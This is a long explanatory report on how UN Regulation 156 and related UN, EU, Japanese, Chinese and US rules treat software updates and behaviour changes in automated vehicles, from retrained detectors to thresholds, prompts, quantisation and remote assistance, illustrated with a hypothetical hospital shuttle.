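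The original Regulation 156 sets rules for the RXSWIN only "where a vehicle type uses RXSWIN". An early proposal from April 2024 would have made the identifier mandatory and let countries stop registering new vehicles without it by 2028, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *UN R156* (2024).

The World Forum adopted a later text, the 01 series of amendments, in November 2025. GlobalAutoRegs' *UN R156* records that 42 of the 43 parties present voted in favour and none voted against. The amendments are meant to introduce requirements for the use of the RXSWIN, according to the European Commission's *Proposal for a Council Decision* (2025). The United Nations' *Amendements au Règlement de l'ONU n° 156* (2026) reports that no party objected within the six months allowed, and that on 4 June 2026 the series became binding on the countries that apply the regulation. In the EU, publication in the Official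 Journal completes the process.

According to a paper on interpreting the series, summarised in GlobalAutoRegs' *UN R156*, a manufacturer that wants to update registered vehicles must assign an identifier, the RXSWIN, for every regulation whose approval it assesses during the update process. It can omit the identifier if it plans no software updates for the system concerned. If the shuttle's manufacturer expects to update the steering software but never the lighting software, it needs an identifier for steering but not for lighting. The paper also proposes removing the duty to declare software versions again each time they change.

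The SUMS declaration and certificate must now state the series they relate to. GlobalAutoRegs' *UN R156* (2025) explains that this is because a management system that satisfied the original regulation may have to change to satisfy the new one. Without the series number, an authority could not tell from the certificate which requirements the auditors had checked.

Japan has asked whether a manufacturer may assign an RXSWIN when it extends an approval from the original regulation to the 01 series, and what happens if another regulation adopts the identifier later. These questions remain open, and the answers will affect many fleets because both situations are common for manufacturers with vehicles already on the road.

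The guidance is changing too. GlobalAutoRegs' *UN R156* (2026) describes a revised interpretation document, which went to the World Forum's session in June 2026. It explains how manufacturers can demonstrate compliance through documents, presentations and audits, and it covers updates after registration. The guidance isn't mandatory. In 2020, the working party on automated vehicles rejected a clarification proposed by CITA, the association of vehicle inspection bodies. According to GlobalAutoRegs' *RE3*, the working party agreed that the interpretation document should not introduce additional requirements indirectly. An authority can therefore use the document to judge whether a manufacturer's assessment is adequate, but it can't refuse an approval merely because the manufacturer chose another method.

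### Putting identifiers into other regulations

Regulation 156 can require a manufacturer to identify the software relevant to steering, but the steering requirements are in Regulation 79. In 2021, Zastrow, who works for the carmaker Stellantis, listed adding the RXSWIN to the regulations for each system as work still to be done. Some regulations already include the RXSWIN. Regulation 171, for example, defines it and has a section on software identification.

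In November 2025 the World Forum added an annex on software identification to its Consolidated Resolution on the Construction of Vehicles, a collection of shared definitions. The resolution doesn't bind manufacturers by itself, so each regulation has to refer to it. According to GlobalAutoRegs, France has urged the UN's working parties to add these references at their earliest convenience, "mindful of other priorities".

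The working party on automated vehicles has a proposal to amend 13 regulations, including those on braking, steering and automated lane-keeping. GlobalAutoRegs' *Proposal for amendments to UN Regulations Nos. 13, 13-H, 79, 89, 130* (2026) would require manufacturers to tell technical services which hardware and software influence the performance of the system under test. The approval form would state the RXSWIN and whether the vehicle stores it.

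The same proposal covers updates to old vehicles. Suppose the manufacturer stops building the shuttle in 2030, but 200 remain in service. Type approval treats a discontinued product as finished, yet the manufacturer will need extensions for updates until the last shuttle leaves service. The proposal would treat production as continuing for this purpose if the manufacturer obtains later extensions for registered vehicles. It would also allow separate approvals for the software on registered and new vehicles where the regulations or hardware have changed in the meantime, and would avoid repeating tests where possible.

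Another working party, on noise and tyres, is considering similar changes to six regulations. One of them, Regulation 138, covers the artificial sound that warns pedestrians of a quiet electric vehicle. Software generates that sound, so an update could make an electric shuttle too quiet to comply.

In February 2026 OICA, the vehicle makers' association, questioned what the provisions would add and warned of circular references, in which Regulation 156 and the system regulations would refer to each other. France replied that the World Forum had requested the work and that the EU was making similar changes to its own legislation (GlobalAutoRegs' *UN R156* (2026)). In September OICA estimated that the World Forum's request would require amendments to more than 100 regulations. It doubted that the working parties could repeat the effort they had just made to adapt the regulations to driverless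 vehicles. France answered that every working party had the same mandate, and the chair postponed the discussion to the next session (GlobalAutoRegs' *Proposal for amendments to UN Regulations Nos. 51, 64, 138, 141, 142* (2026)).

France's replies explain who ordered the work, but they don't really answer OICA's question about its value. A better answer is that only the steering regulation can define which software influences steering performance, and a manufacturer that decides this alone may leave out a relevant program. The objection about workload is stronger, so it would make sense to begin with the systems whose software manufacturers update most often.

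GlobalAutoRegs' *Proposed changes to GRVA/2026/27* lists changes that would narrow the proposal by removing Regulation 155. Almost any software can affect cyber security, so an identifier for that regulation would probably have changed too often to be useful. The changes would also drop a requirement for vehicles approved under the lane-keeping and driver-assistance regulations to meet the 01 series. In September the working party asked for an official version of an amended text for its next session, so it has not yet adopted the proposal.

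Even a complete set of identifiers would leave a problem with registered vehicles, because type approval covers a design, while national registration law decides whether a particular shuttle may stay on the road after a change. Zastrow also called for countries to harmonise those laws so that manufacturers could send approval-relevant updates to registered vehicles. A November 2025 workshop returned to the subject, and its action plan, described in GlobalAutoRegs' *Software Updates Workshops (GRVA-WS-SU) reports to GRVA*, includes a numbering system for approval extensions that result from software updates. Such numbering would help an inspector establish which extension applies to a particular shuttle.

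### What ISO 24089 adds

Regulation 156 lists the processes a manufacturer must have but gives little detail on how to organise them. ISO 24089, the international standard for software update engineering in road vehicles, provides some of that detail. The Vehicle Certification Agency calls it the closest applicable standard. In March 2025 the World Forum adopted a mapping between the two, which GlobalAutoRegs describes as an aid to understanding and implementing the regulation.

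The standard, published in 2023, covers the organisation, individual projects, the servers that distribute updates, the vehicle itself, the assembly of an update package and the campaign that delivers it to a group of vehicles. The regulation applies only to the vehicle manufacturer, but suppliers can also follow the standard. The shuttle's manufacturer could require the detector company to follow it when preparing new weights, so that each delivery includes the version, dependency and compatibility information the manufacturer needs for its own assessment.

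Whether an update needs approval depends on the approvals the vehicle holds, not on ISO 24089. Two manufacturers that follow the standard equally well could reach different conclusions about the same retrained detector. An auditor can accept conformity with the standard as evidence of an orderly process, but still has to examine the resulting decisions.

### Japan, China and the United States

National rules for registered vehicles differ enough that OICA and CLEPA, the suppliers' association, submitted a comparison of them to the UN in November 2022. GlobalAutoRegs' *UN R156* (2022) lists the submission.

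Since November 2020, Japan's Road Transport Vehicle Act has required permission from the transport minister to modify the software of a vehicle in use if an unsuitable program could make the vehicle fail the safety standards. Applicants must show that they can manage cyber security and software updates competently, and that the modified vehicle will meet the standards. A public testing agency carries out the technical examination.

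In Japan, the display fix would not need permission, the higher speed limit almost certainly would, and the retrained detector probably would. The Japanese test is based on what a bad version of the program could do, and a bad pedestrian detector could make the shuttle unsafe. Under Regulation 156, the manufacturer instead considers how the update itself affects an approval, which leaves more room to argue that an improved detector changes nothing important.

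China has a technical standard for software updates and also requires manufacturers to file them. The mandatory standard, GB 44496-2024, has applied to new vehicle types since January 2026. Like Regulation 156, it requires a management system and sets requirements for the vehicle. A separate notice, issued in April 2022 by a centre of the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology, requires manufacturers to file information about their update capability, their vehicle types and each over-the-air update.

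What follows depends on the content of the update:

- If it doesn't change the vehicle's technical performance in areas such as safety, energy use, emissions or theft protection, the manufacturer can proceed after filing.
- If it does affect those areas, the manufacturer must submit evidence that the vehicle still complies. If it changes the technical parameters in the vehicle's market approval, the manufacturer must first have that approval amended.
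- If it concerns automated driving at level 3 or above, where the system performs the whole driving task while engaged, the ministry must approve it.

The Chinese authorities would therefore hear about even the display fix if the manufacturer sent it wirelessly. The retrained detector would need the ministry's approval because it is part of an automated driving function, whether or not the earlier test results still cover it. The Chinese rules are simpler to apply than Regulation 156 and leave the manufacturer less discretion, but even a small correction to the detector has to wait for approval.

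In the United States, where manufacturers certify their own vehicles, federal vehicle safety law requires no prior approval for any of the three updates. It does forbid the manufacturer to knowingly make inoperative, including through software, any equipment that a safety standard requires. States may set their own conditions. California, for example, ties its permits for driverless vehicles to the operating conditions described in the company's application, so the company may need the state's agreement before it raises the speed limit. The manufacturer could send the retrained detector to every shuttle on the day it judged the update ready, and NHTSA would normally examine the detector only if a defect came to light afterwards.

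## Judging behaviour changes that leave the model weights unchanged

A retrained detector arrives as a new file of weights, which gives the manufacturer an obvious reason to test it. The shuttle can also begin to drive differently while its weights stay the same, for example when an engineer edits a setting, a server sends a new map, or the operator's staff start giving different advice. Regulation 156 doesn't mention weights, so whether it applies to such a change depends on how the change reaches the vehicle and what it affects there.

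Four questions are enough to classify most cases:

1. Is the thing that changed software? On the regulation's definition, anything that exists only on a distant server or in a person's head isn't.
2. Does it arrive as an update, meaning a package that takes software to a new version?
3. Does it affect a characteristic that the authority approved, or make the approval tests out of date?
4. Would any identifier reveal it? The candidates are the RXSWIN, the version numbers behind it and the hashes of the files.

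The table applies these questions to the shuttle, again assuming that it has EU approval for its automated driving. The rows on text instructions and retrieved examples also assume that a later version uses a language-based driving model.

| Change | Software? | Arrives as an update? | Affects an approved characteristic? | Would an identifier reveal it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Planner costs | Yes | Yes, if packaged | Often | Hash of the settings file |
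| Detection threshold | Yes | Yes, if packaged | Yes, because the braking tests used the old value | Hash of the settings file |
| Driving style | Yes | Yes when the manufacturer adds or edits a style, no when someone selects one | Only if the authority didn't assess that style | Not the selection |
| Feature switched on remotely | Yes | Probably, as a change of configuration | Yes, if it was off at approval and matters to driving | Only if the records include settings |
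| Map stored on the vehicle | Yes | Yes | Sometimes | Hash of the map |
| Larger service area | Yes, if a file on the vehicle defines it | Yes for a file, doubtful for a server | Yes | Hash of the file, if there is one |
| Text instructions | Yes, if stored on the vehicle | Doubtful if a server sends them | Probably | Hash of the text |
| Retrieved examples | Yes, if stored on the vehicle | Doubtful if a server sends them | Probably | Hash of the database |
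| New inference library | Yes | Yes | Unknown until tested | Version number and hash |
| Lower numerical precision | Yes | Yes | Probably | Hash of the converted file or runtime settings |
| Remote human advice | No | No | Possibly | No |
| Stored memory | Yes | No, because the vehicle writes it | Possibly | No |
| Changed surroundings | No | No | The assumptions behind the approval may fail | No |

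The RXSWIN does not reliably detect such changes, because it need not change unless the approval does. According to GlobalAutoRegs, the UK proposed a supplement in March 2026 on the use of the RXSWIN in Regulation 160, which covers event data recorders. An identifier in the crash data would help investigators, but it might not reveal a changed braking threshold. Hashes are more sensitive if the manufacturer hashes its settings as well as its programs.

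### How far "configuration parameters" reaches

The definition of a software update ends with the words "including a change of the configuration parameters". On the natural reading, a manufacturer that sends the shuttle only a new braking threshold has sent an update. The wording also allows a narrower reading, in which a parameter change counts only when it comes with a new version of a program.

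Other paragraphs in the text that Glama hosts support the broad reading. Paragraph 7.1.2.2 requires the manufacturer to document the configuration of approved systems before and after each update, including "any relevant vehicle or system parameters". Paragraph 7.1.1.9 concerns whether an update will enable a function, which often takes only a changed setting. The narrow reading would also let a manufacturer avoid the regulation by not changing the version number. An authority can therefore be fairly confident that Regulation 156 already covers settings that arrive in a package.

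The reading is weaker for data that the shuttle uses without installing. The regulation defines an over-the-air update as "any method of making data transfers wirelessly". This describes how an update is delivered, so a message from the route service must first be an update to qualify, even though the words alone would cover every such message. The regulation also defines execution as installing and activating an update that the vehicle has downloaded. The shuttle follows the route for its 9.40 trip and then discards it, without installing it.

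The practical duties for wireless updates make sense for a monthly package but not for a route message every ten minutes. After a failed update, the vehicle must be able to restore the previous version or enter a safe state. The manufacturer must also be able to tell the user beforehand what the update is for and how long it will take.

Persistence is a workable way to distinguish configuration from input. Data that the shuttle stores and uses until something replaces them function as configuration, while data it uses once are closer to a sensor reading. The regulation doesn't make this distinction, however, and a manufacturer can change which category a setting falls into. For example, if the shuttle fetches its braking threshold from a server at the start of each trip instead of storing it, the manufacturer can describe the threshold as an input, even though the shuttle brakes exactly as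 before.

An authority should reject that description, since it approved the shuttle with a particular threshold and the value still governs braking. But it would have less text to rely on, because there is no package to assess, no list of target vehicles and no moment of installation. The manufacturer can reduce the doubt by stating in its information package which values the server may send, and by programming the shuttle to refuse any others.

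### A threshold raised from 0.5 to 0.7

Suppose passengers complain that the shuttle keeps stopping for litter bins. The engineers collect recordings of 12,000 encounters, of which 2,000 involve a pedestrian in the shuttle's path and 10,000 involve something else. For each one they note the highest confidence score the detector gave while there was still time to brake. The figures are invented:

| Highest score | Pedestrians | Other objects |
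|---|---|---|
| Below 0.5 | 20 | 9,400 |
| 0.5 to 0.6 | 12 | 260 |
| 0.6 to 0.7 | 18 | 140 |
| Above 0.7 | 1,950 | 200 |

With the threshold at 0.5, the shuttle misses 20 pedestrians (1%) and makes 600 false stops. At 0.7, it misses 50 pedestrians (2.5%) and makes 200 false stops. Raising the threshold therefore avoids about 13 false stops for each additional pedestrian the shuttle misses.

The weights and scores are identical in both cases. The new threshold changes only how the shuttle responds to the scores, whereas retraining would have changed the scores for the same images.

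Whether the trade is acceptable depends on facts outside the table. False stops can hurt people too, especially on a hospital shuttle, where a frail passenger may be standing. Another sensor may detect some of the 30 additional missed pedestrians. The engineers also need to know who those 30 are. If the recordings include 100 wheelchair users, and the shuttle used to miss four of them but now misses 28, the miss rate is 2.5% overall but 28% for wheelchair users, who are especially likely to be near a hospital.

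A higher threshold also delays braking for people the shuttle does detect. Suppose a pedestrian's score reaches 0.5 at 30 metres and 0.7 at 22 metres. At 30 kilometres an hour, with half a second to react and braking at 3 metres per second squared, the shuttle needs about 15.7 metres to stop. Raising the threshold from 0.5 to 0.7 therefore cuts its margin from 14.3 metres to 6.3, but the table counts both cases as successes.

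Under Regulation 156, the manufacturer should treat the new threshold as it would a retrained detector, because the authority tested a shuttle that braked at a threshold of 0.5. Neither a check of the weights nor an ordinary SBOM would reveal the change, because the weights, components and versions are the same.

### Planner costs, maps and a utility pole

Many planners give each possible path a penalty and choose the path with the lowest one. The penalty may combine delay, discomfort and the chance of a collision multiplied by a score for the damage. Suppose the shuttle can pull in beside a pole with a 20% chance of touching it, or stop in the lane with a penalty of 5 for the delay. If the damage score for a pole is 10, pulling in has a penalty of 2 and the shuttle pulls in. If the score is 100, pulling in has a penalty of 20 and the shuttle stops in the lane, even though the detector's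 output is the same.

On 21 May 2024, an empty Waymo car in Phoenix was pulling over in an alley to collect a passenger when it hit a wooden utility pole at 8 miles (13 kilometres) an hour. The poles in the alley stood level with the roadway, without a kerb. In its recall report to NHTSA, Waymo attributed the crash to the low damage score its software had assigned the pole and to a map that showed no hard road edge between the pole and the drivable surface. In June, Waymo recalled 672 vehicles and corrected both the software and the map. The fix may not have needed new model weights, although a damage score can come from a trained network.

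Both corrections would be easy to classify under Regulation 156, because each put new data on the vehicle for it to use from then on. Continuous map updates are harder to handle. When several updates have similar content, the regulation allows a single user notice to cover the group, but it has no similar provision for the manufacturer's assessment of their effects. That is sensible, because a file that moves a bus stop can look much like one that deletes a road edge.

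A larger service area is easier to judge. Suppose the operator wants the shuttle to stop at a primary school as well as the station and the hospital. The EU approval covers a predefined area or route, so adding the stop changes what the authority approved. The existing tests may also be inadequate, because small children are harder to see than adults and more likely to run into the road.

The route service could send the shuttle to the school without anyone changing a file on the vehicle. The manufacturer can prevent this by storing the approved area on the shuttle and making it reject any route that leaves the area. Enlarging the area would then require a packaged change, which the manufacturer would have to assess and record.

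### Driving styles, remote features and the rolling stop

Tesla's 2022 recall concerned a driving behaviour the company had designed deliberately. Its "Full Self-Driving" beta, a driver-supervised assistance system, included a "rolling stop" that let the car pass an all-way stop sign without halting. According to Tesla's recall report, the car did this only if the feature was on, its speed was below 5.6 miles (9 kilometres) an hour, visibility was sufficient and every road into the junction had a limit of 30 miles an hour or less. The car also had to detect no relevant moving cars, pedestrians or cyclists nearby.

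Tesla knew of no crashes from the feature. After meetings with NHTSA in January 2022, the company recalled 53,822 cars and switched the feature off with an over-the-air update. The feature's conditions read like written rules and numerical limits, so Tesla could probably have added or removed the behaviour without retraining any networks. An inspector who compared the networks before and after the recall might have found no difference.

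The manufacturer of a vehicle with a menu of driving styles has to distinguish creating a style from choosing one. Suppose the authority assessed a shuttle in both "calm" and "brisk" modes. The operator can then switch between them without an update, just as a driver can turn on the headlights. If the manufacturer adds "brisk" after approval, or shortens the distance the shuttle keeps from cyclists, it has issued an update and must assess it. If "brisk" was on the menu from the start but the technical service tested only "calm", the approval has a gap that no later update will reveal. The shuttle should also log its active mode, because the software identifiers won't show which mode it was in when it hit someone.

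A remote command that activates dormant software fits the broad reading of "configuration parameters". Paragraph 7.1.1.9 covers any function that an update enables after approval, but it covers a function that an update disables only if legislation defines that function. A manufacturer might, for example, remotely switch off an optional announcement that tells blind passengers which side the doors will open on. If no vehicle law mentions the announcement, paragraph 7.1.1.9 may not apply. Paragraph 7.1.1.10 probably still applies, because it covers alterations to the vehicle's functionality since registration.

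### Text instructions and retrieved examples

The text given to a language-based driving model may be a standing instruction, such as "keep well clear of cyclists", or a set of examples that another program retrieves from a database. Recent simulations show that either can change how the model drives, even when its weights stay the same.

The clearest evidence comes from *PersonaDrive* (2026), which used one trained model throughout and changed only which database of examples it searched, with a separate database for each driving style. Average speed was 19.8% higher in the aggressive style than in the conservative one, acceleration was 24.9% higher, and a measure of comfort was 15.7% lower. Braking distance grows with the square of speed, so at the same deceleration a vehicle travelling 19.8% faster needs about 44% more distance to brake.

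The overall driving score in *PersonaDrive*, which rewards finishing the route and penalises collisions and red-light violations, stayed within 2.4% across the three styles. An authority that had approved the shuttle's following distances would consider replacing the database an important change, but a manufacturer that compared only this score before and after the replacement might conclude that nothing important had changed.

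Changing only the wording had a much weaker effect in the same experiment. When the researchers named the driving style in plain language for another model, SimLingo, its speed was 6.2% higher under the aggressive style than under the conservative one, its acceleration followed no clear order across styles, and its driving score changed by less than 1%. How much an instruction affects driving seems to depend on whether the model was trained to act on it.

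*Drive My Way* (2026) describes a model trained with different rewards for different driving-style instructions. The rewards included a limit on time to collision, the time until two vehicles would hit each other if neither changed course or speed, and this limit was looser for aggressive driving. When the trained model met a blocked road in simulation, it overtook at once under an aggressive instruction. Under a conservative one, it slowed down, then stopped or followed at low speed until the oncoming lane was clear. The same weights produced both behaviours, depending on the instruction, so an authority that tests such a model under only one instruction tests only part of what the weights can do.

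A manufacturer could measure the effect of new wording with the method in *Instructions Before Actions* (2026). The researchers freeze the model and the traffic scene, replace the instruction with another legal one, and check whether the predicted manoeuvre matches the new request. They then subtract the matches that would have occurred anyway:

Gain = 100 × (accuracy with the instruction − accuracy without any instruction)

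Suppose the model performs the requested manoeuvre in 80 of 100 scenes, but would have done so in 35 without any instruction. The instruction's gain is 45 percentage points. *Instructions Before Actions* cautions that a changed manoeuvre is not necessarily correct, and that a model that samples its outputs at random may vary even when the instruction is the same. The manufacturer should therefore also run the old instruction twice to see how much the outputs differ by chance.

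A test on a frozen scene also can't show what happens after the model acts. *ICR-Drive* (2026) argues for testing instructions in closed-loop simulation, where each action changes what the model faces next, because a small misreading can grow into a missed turn or a traffic violation. It cites earlier work on vision-language models in which slight changes of wording substantially changed results. Correcting a typo in the shuttle's standing instructions would therefore call for at least a short test, though correcting one on the passenger display would not.

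If the shuttle stores its instructions or examples, they are digital data, and a new set sent as a package should count as an update. If a server adds them to each request, it is unclear whether changing them counts as an update, as with other off-board inputs. The consequences could be larger than for a route message, because one edited sentence could within seconds change how the whole fleet drives.

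### A new inference library or lower precision

A new inference library is clearly a software update, but the manufacturer can't know whether it affects the approval without running the detector on both versions.

Whether lowering precision leaves the weights unchanged depends on how it is done. If an engineer allows the library to use shorter numbers during calculation, the weights file can stay identical. If the engineer converts the file to 8-bit numbers, every weight may be rounded and the hash will change, even though nobody has retrained the network. The conversion leaves a trace in the manufacturer's records, but the change in calculation may not, unless those records include the library's settings.

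*MLPerf Automotive* (2025), a benchmark that compares the speed of vehicle processors, suggests what the industry regards as a normal loss of accuracy. Two driving models that ran in a mixture of 8-bit and 16-bit numbers kept between 99% and 99.9% of their full-precision accuracy, and the benchmark's minimum is 99%. That minimum would be too lenient for a pedestrian detector. If the shuttle's detector finds 98% of pedestrians, a fall to 99% of that figure would raise the share it misses from 2% to about 3%.

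Rounding can also cause most of its accuracy loss in one part of a network. *FALCON* (2026) describes a network that labels the space around a vehicle from camera images. Converting the step that combines the camera views to 8-bit numbers would have cut the network's accuracy score from 31.43 to 22.01, so the designers used 16-bit numbers there. The converted image network matched the full-precision version equally closely on the circuit board and in simulation, so the loss came from the rounding and not from the board. This suggests that a manufacturer with a similar design could find much of the loss in simulation.

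*A Closed-Loop Evaluation of Capability Loss and Recovery in Compressed Driving Policies* (2026) tested whether such losses affect driving. A small network and its 16-bit version both passed all five stages of a simulated driving test, but the 8-bit version failed the two that involved stopping. The 8-bit version was also about one and a half times as fast as the original, so an engineer who looked only at speed would have preferred it. The network had 6,210 parameters, far fewer than a real pedestrian detector. Larger networks may tolerate rounding better, but the failures are still a concern for the shuttle because stopping is its most important task.

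More extreme rounding produced larger failures in *Saliency-Aware Quantized Imitation Learning for Efficient Robotic Control* (2025). The researchers reduced an end-to-end driving model to 4-bit numbers and ran it through dense simulated traffic. They compared simple rounding with their own method, which retrains the network to compensate. The table gives the share of trips that succeeded:

| Town and weather | Full precision | 4-bit, rounded only | 4-bit, retrained |
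|---|---|---|---|
| Both familiar | 82% | 34% | 80% |
| Familiar town, new weather | 74% | 43% | 72% |
| New town, familiar weather | 80% | 36% | 72% |
| Both new | 68% | 29% | 68% |

Ordinary testing would catch a version that failed two-thirds of its trips, and few manufacturers would release it. Versions with smaller losses in performance are more likely to reach the road.

Faster software can also improve driving. *FlashDrive* (2026) accelerated NVIDIA's Alpamayo 1.5 driving model with 4-bit weights and several changes to how it processes images and plans. In simulation, the time for each decision fell from 1,150 to 463 milliseconds, so at 30 kilometres an hour the shuttle would travel about 5.7 metres less during each decision. The collision rate fell from 0.19 to 0.15 and the rate of leaving the road from 0.41 to 0.32, but driving in the wrong lane rose from 0.45 to 0.51. Because *FlashDrive*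 made the changes together, it is unclear how much of the difference came from the lower precision. A manufacturer that releases several changes together has the same problem explaining to an authority which change affected which function.

### Advice from people, stored memory and changed surroundings

Some behaviour changes involve no release by the manufacturer. Suppose the shuttle stops behind a delivery van, and one of the operator's staff looks through its cameras and tells it to pass on the left. A UK paper from October 2026, summarised by GlobalAutoRegs, calls this remote assistance, meaning that a person supplies information while the ADS continues to drive. It distinguishes this from remote driving, in which a person performs the driving task; remote fleet management, which involves only observation; and remote termination, which disables the system's features until someone lifts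 the restriction.

The advice reaches the shuttle as data, but it is not software, and calling it an update would be a stretch. If the manufacturer changes the shuttle's software so that it accepts advice to cross a solid line, that is an update. If the operator rewrites its staff manual to recommend crossing solid lines more often, no file on the vehicle changes, but every shuttle may start crossing them more often. If the operator replaces its staff with a language model, the shuttle will receive the same kind of message from a different source, and Regulation 156 still won't provide an obvious point at which to assess the change.

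The UK suggests first settling the categories and definitions in a supplement that adds no requirements. Rules might follow on how an ADS should behave when expected remote support doesn't arrive. This case matters for the shuttle, which might otherwise block the hospital entrance behind the van. The UK's suggestion doesn't settle what to do when support arrives but is bad.

Stored memory raises a different problem. Suppose the shuttle keeps notes on places where it has stopped unnecessarily, and learns to ignore a life-size cardboard nurse outside the hospital pharmacy. The notes are digital data inside an electronic control system, so they are software under the regulation's definition. But because the vehicle writes them itself, nobody issues a package, selects target vehicles or confirms compatibility, and 40 shuttles that left the factory identical will gradually diverge.

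The authority can assess the program that writes and reads the memory, including limits on what it may store. Under Regulation 156, it has no routine occasion to assess the memory's contents. A hash of the contents would be of little use because it would change after every trip. The danger in this case is that the shuttle may be less cautious when a real nurse stands where the cardboard one did. A sensible limit would let memory make the shuttle more cautious but never less.

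Last, the surroundings can change while the vehicle stays the same. A hedge grows across a camera's view of a crossing, electric scooters become popular, or the hospital opens a new wing and twice as many people cross the road. The detector gives the same output for the same image as it did at approval, but it now receives different images. There is no update to assess under Regulation 156. If the manufacturer learns of the problem, it will do so by monitoring the shuttles in service, which Regulation 185 addresses.

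### The UN group's account of retraining

The UN's informal working group on artificial intelligence is drafting a reference document on AI in regulated vehicle safety systems. In June 2026 the World Forum extended the group's mandate by a year so that it could submit a formal version in June 2027, according to GlobalAutoRegs. In July the group discussed restructuring the draft to separate core concepts from their implementation.

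GlobalAutoRegs summarises an account of learning in which regulated safety systems don't learn continuously (through incremental training during operation), and each retrained network is a new system version.

For the shuttle's detector, this is accurate and useful. It rules out the argument that a retrained network is the same product because its structure, inputs and outputs are the same. However, it counts only training as producing a new version, and most of the changes in this section have other causes. It doesn't cover a threshold of 0.7, a replaced database of driving examples or a note about a cardboard nurse. The memory case is the most troublesome, because the shuttle's behaviour changes through experience without training, so it falls outside the definition of continuous learning.

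A rule that relied on retraining alone could also direct scrutiny at the wrong change. In the 4-bit experiment, simple rounding made the network drive far worse, and retraining repaired most of the damage. Under the group's description, the retrained network would clearly be a new version, but the rounded one would not. Regulation 156 avoids this problem because a converted file is an update whether or not anyone trained it.

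GlobalAutoRegs' *Draft Reference Document for the use of Artificial Intelligence* lists seven risks that apply across a system's whole life, including poor documentation and traceability, inadequate governance and "process drift". Process drift could include remote staff slowly changing how they advise the shuttles. But the list doesn't establish who must report a risk, and the draft's practices for managing risks are illustrative.

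Earlier UN recommendations on AI in vehicles instead focused on the effect of a change. As GlobalAutoRegs summarises them, software updates from AI functionality should not significantly modify certified functions without renewed certification. This test would apply to the new threshold if missing 30 more pedestrians in 2,000 counts as significant, as it surely should. But the test refers to software updates, so it offers little help with judging remote advice or memory.

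In October 2026, the Netherlands proposed another approach, an audited management system for AI alongside those for cyber security and software updates. According to GlobalAutoRegs, it would cover data, model development, testing, change control and monitoring in operation, and manufacturers would not need a new approval for each model update. Change control could extend to prompts, databases and server settings, whether or not the law counts changes to them as updates. However, manufacturers already decide for themselves which updates affect an approval, and under this system they would face even fewer outside checks on the changes that are hardest to judge.

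Japan has asked the UN's group on automated driving to consider end-to-end systems separately, first listing the issues and then considering possible requirements. Its concerns, also summarised by GlobalAutoRegs, include that it is hard to see how such systems decide, reproduce their behaviour and trace the causes of accidents. Reproducibility matters a great deal when a change leaves the weights alone, because if investigators can't make a vehicle repeat a manoeuvre under its old settings, they will struggle to establish whether the new ones caused it.

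## Showing that the changed system is still safe

Once the manufacturer knows that a change could affect how the shuttle drives, it has to show that the changed shuttle is safe. Regulation 185 and Global Technical Regulation 26 set out how to do this for an ADS, but they leave most of the safety argument to the manufacturer.

### What the UN rules require

When Japan's co-chair presented the two drafts to the World Forum in March 2026, he explained that they rely less on strict test methods and pass/fail criteria than on the manufacturer's safety management system, its safety case and in-service monitoring (GlobalAutoRegs). Under the general standard, an ADS must perform "at least to the level of a competent and careful human driver" and create no unreasonable risk.

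The safety management system is the set of processes a manufacturer uses to control safety from development until the last vehicle leaves service. Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles*, a law firm's account of the January draft, explains that the system includes periodic independent audits, internal and external. If an engineer can raise the shuttle's braking threshold without the safety team knowing, the system is faulty even if the new threshold happens to be safe.

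The safety case consists of claims, arguments and evidence. One claim might be that the shuttle stops for a pedestrian on a wet road at 30 kilometres an hour. The argument is the explanation of how the detector, planner and brakes achieve this together, and the evidence includes test results. According to *UN automated driving regulation* (Gardner, 2026), no one method is sufficient, so the evidence as a whole must come from simulation, track tests and public roads. The authority evaluates that evidence and may ask for demonstrations, audits or further tests, according to Sidley.

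After approval, the manufacturer must monitor its vehicles, investigate what goes wrong and report to the authority. This is how it should learn of changes outside the vehicle, such as the new hospital wing. Consumer Reports (2026), the American consumer organisation, describes three kinds of reporting in the draft: prompt notification of critical occurrences, short-term reports on significant and critical events, and periodic reports on broader trends.

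The general standard compares the ADS with a competent and careful human driver, not with the previous version of the ADS. As worded, it would allow an update that made the shuttle worse, provided the shuttle still drove as well as that driver. A sensible manufacturer would add its own rule that no version may be worse than the last without a recorded reason.

Draft guidance summarised by GlobalAutoRegs also lets the manufacturer choose how to compare the system with a human driver. It can use a model of a reference driver, a set of expected behaviours, or a combination, and the guidance gives none of these preference. The manufacturer should choose the method before it sees the new version's results, so that it can't pick whichever one the new version passes.

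Regulation 185 is due to take effect at the end of January 2027, although the United Nations treaty notice lets a country accept the regulation and decline to apply it from that date. The World Forum is not due to vote on the guidance until March 2027, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *Proposal for Guidance and Interpretation document on Global Technical Regulation* (2026). The first applicants may therefore have to work from a draft of the guidance, although it explains the requirements and adds no obligations.

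Global Technical Regulation 26 applies to manufacturers only through national law. In the United States, NHTSA is preparing voluntary guidance on safety cases, safety management systems and other subjects, and will take comments until 31 July 2027. Gardner expects the UN rules to inform technical approval in Britain, where the Automated Vehicles Act 2024 adds separate authorisation and licensing.

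### Updates, cyber security and suppliers

The adopted text of Regulation 185, document ECE/TRANS/WP.29/2026/137, works alongside Regulations 155 and 156. An earlier draft of the ADS rules had a separate paragraph on validating software updates. In November 2025 the UK proposed deleting it, arguing that it should have been removed when the drafting group approved new provisions on cyber security and updates (GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2025)). Without that paragraph, the duty to retest a changed system follows mainly from the safety case, because a claim about the old detector doesn't support a claim about the new one. Subjects for the next round of amendments include how large a change must be before the authority reassesses it.

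Regulation 185 also has rules for approving software after production ends, similar to those proposed for the older regulations, according to GlobalAutoRegs.

For cyber security, the draft Global Technical Regulation required each vehicle to record safety-related data and protect them from unauthorised access or manipulation. This protects the evidence as well as the vehicle, because if someone could alter the shuttle's log after a crash, nobody could be sure which detector was running or what it had detected.

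The detector's supplier can't get separate approval for its part of the ADS. The UK and its approval authority have begun to consider approving a complete ADS as a separate unit, which could avoid repeated assessments when several vehicle makers buy the same system. In their October paper, they also foresee difficulty in splitting the requirements, unclear legal responsibility and suppliers withholding information (GlobalAutoRegs). For now, the shuttle's manufacturer has to make the whole safety argument. If the supplier won't explain what it changed, the manufacturer has to reopen every claim that depends on the detector.

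### The EU and Chinese rules

The EU already applies a similar method in *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022), which combines performance requirements and tests with a safety management system, checks on the manufacturer's simulations and in-service reports. The Commission has since amended the regulation, and the current consolidated version dates from 24 March 2026.

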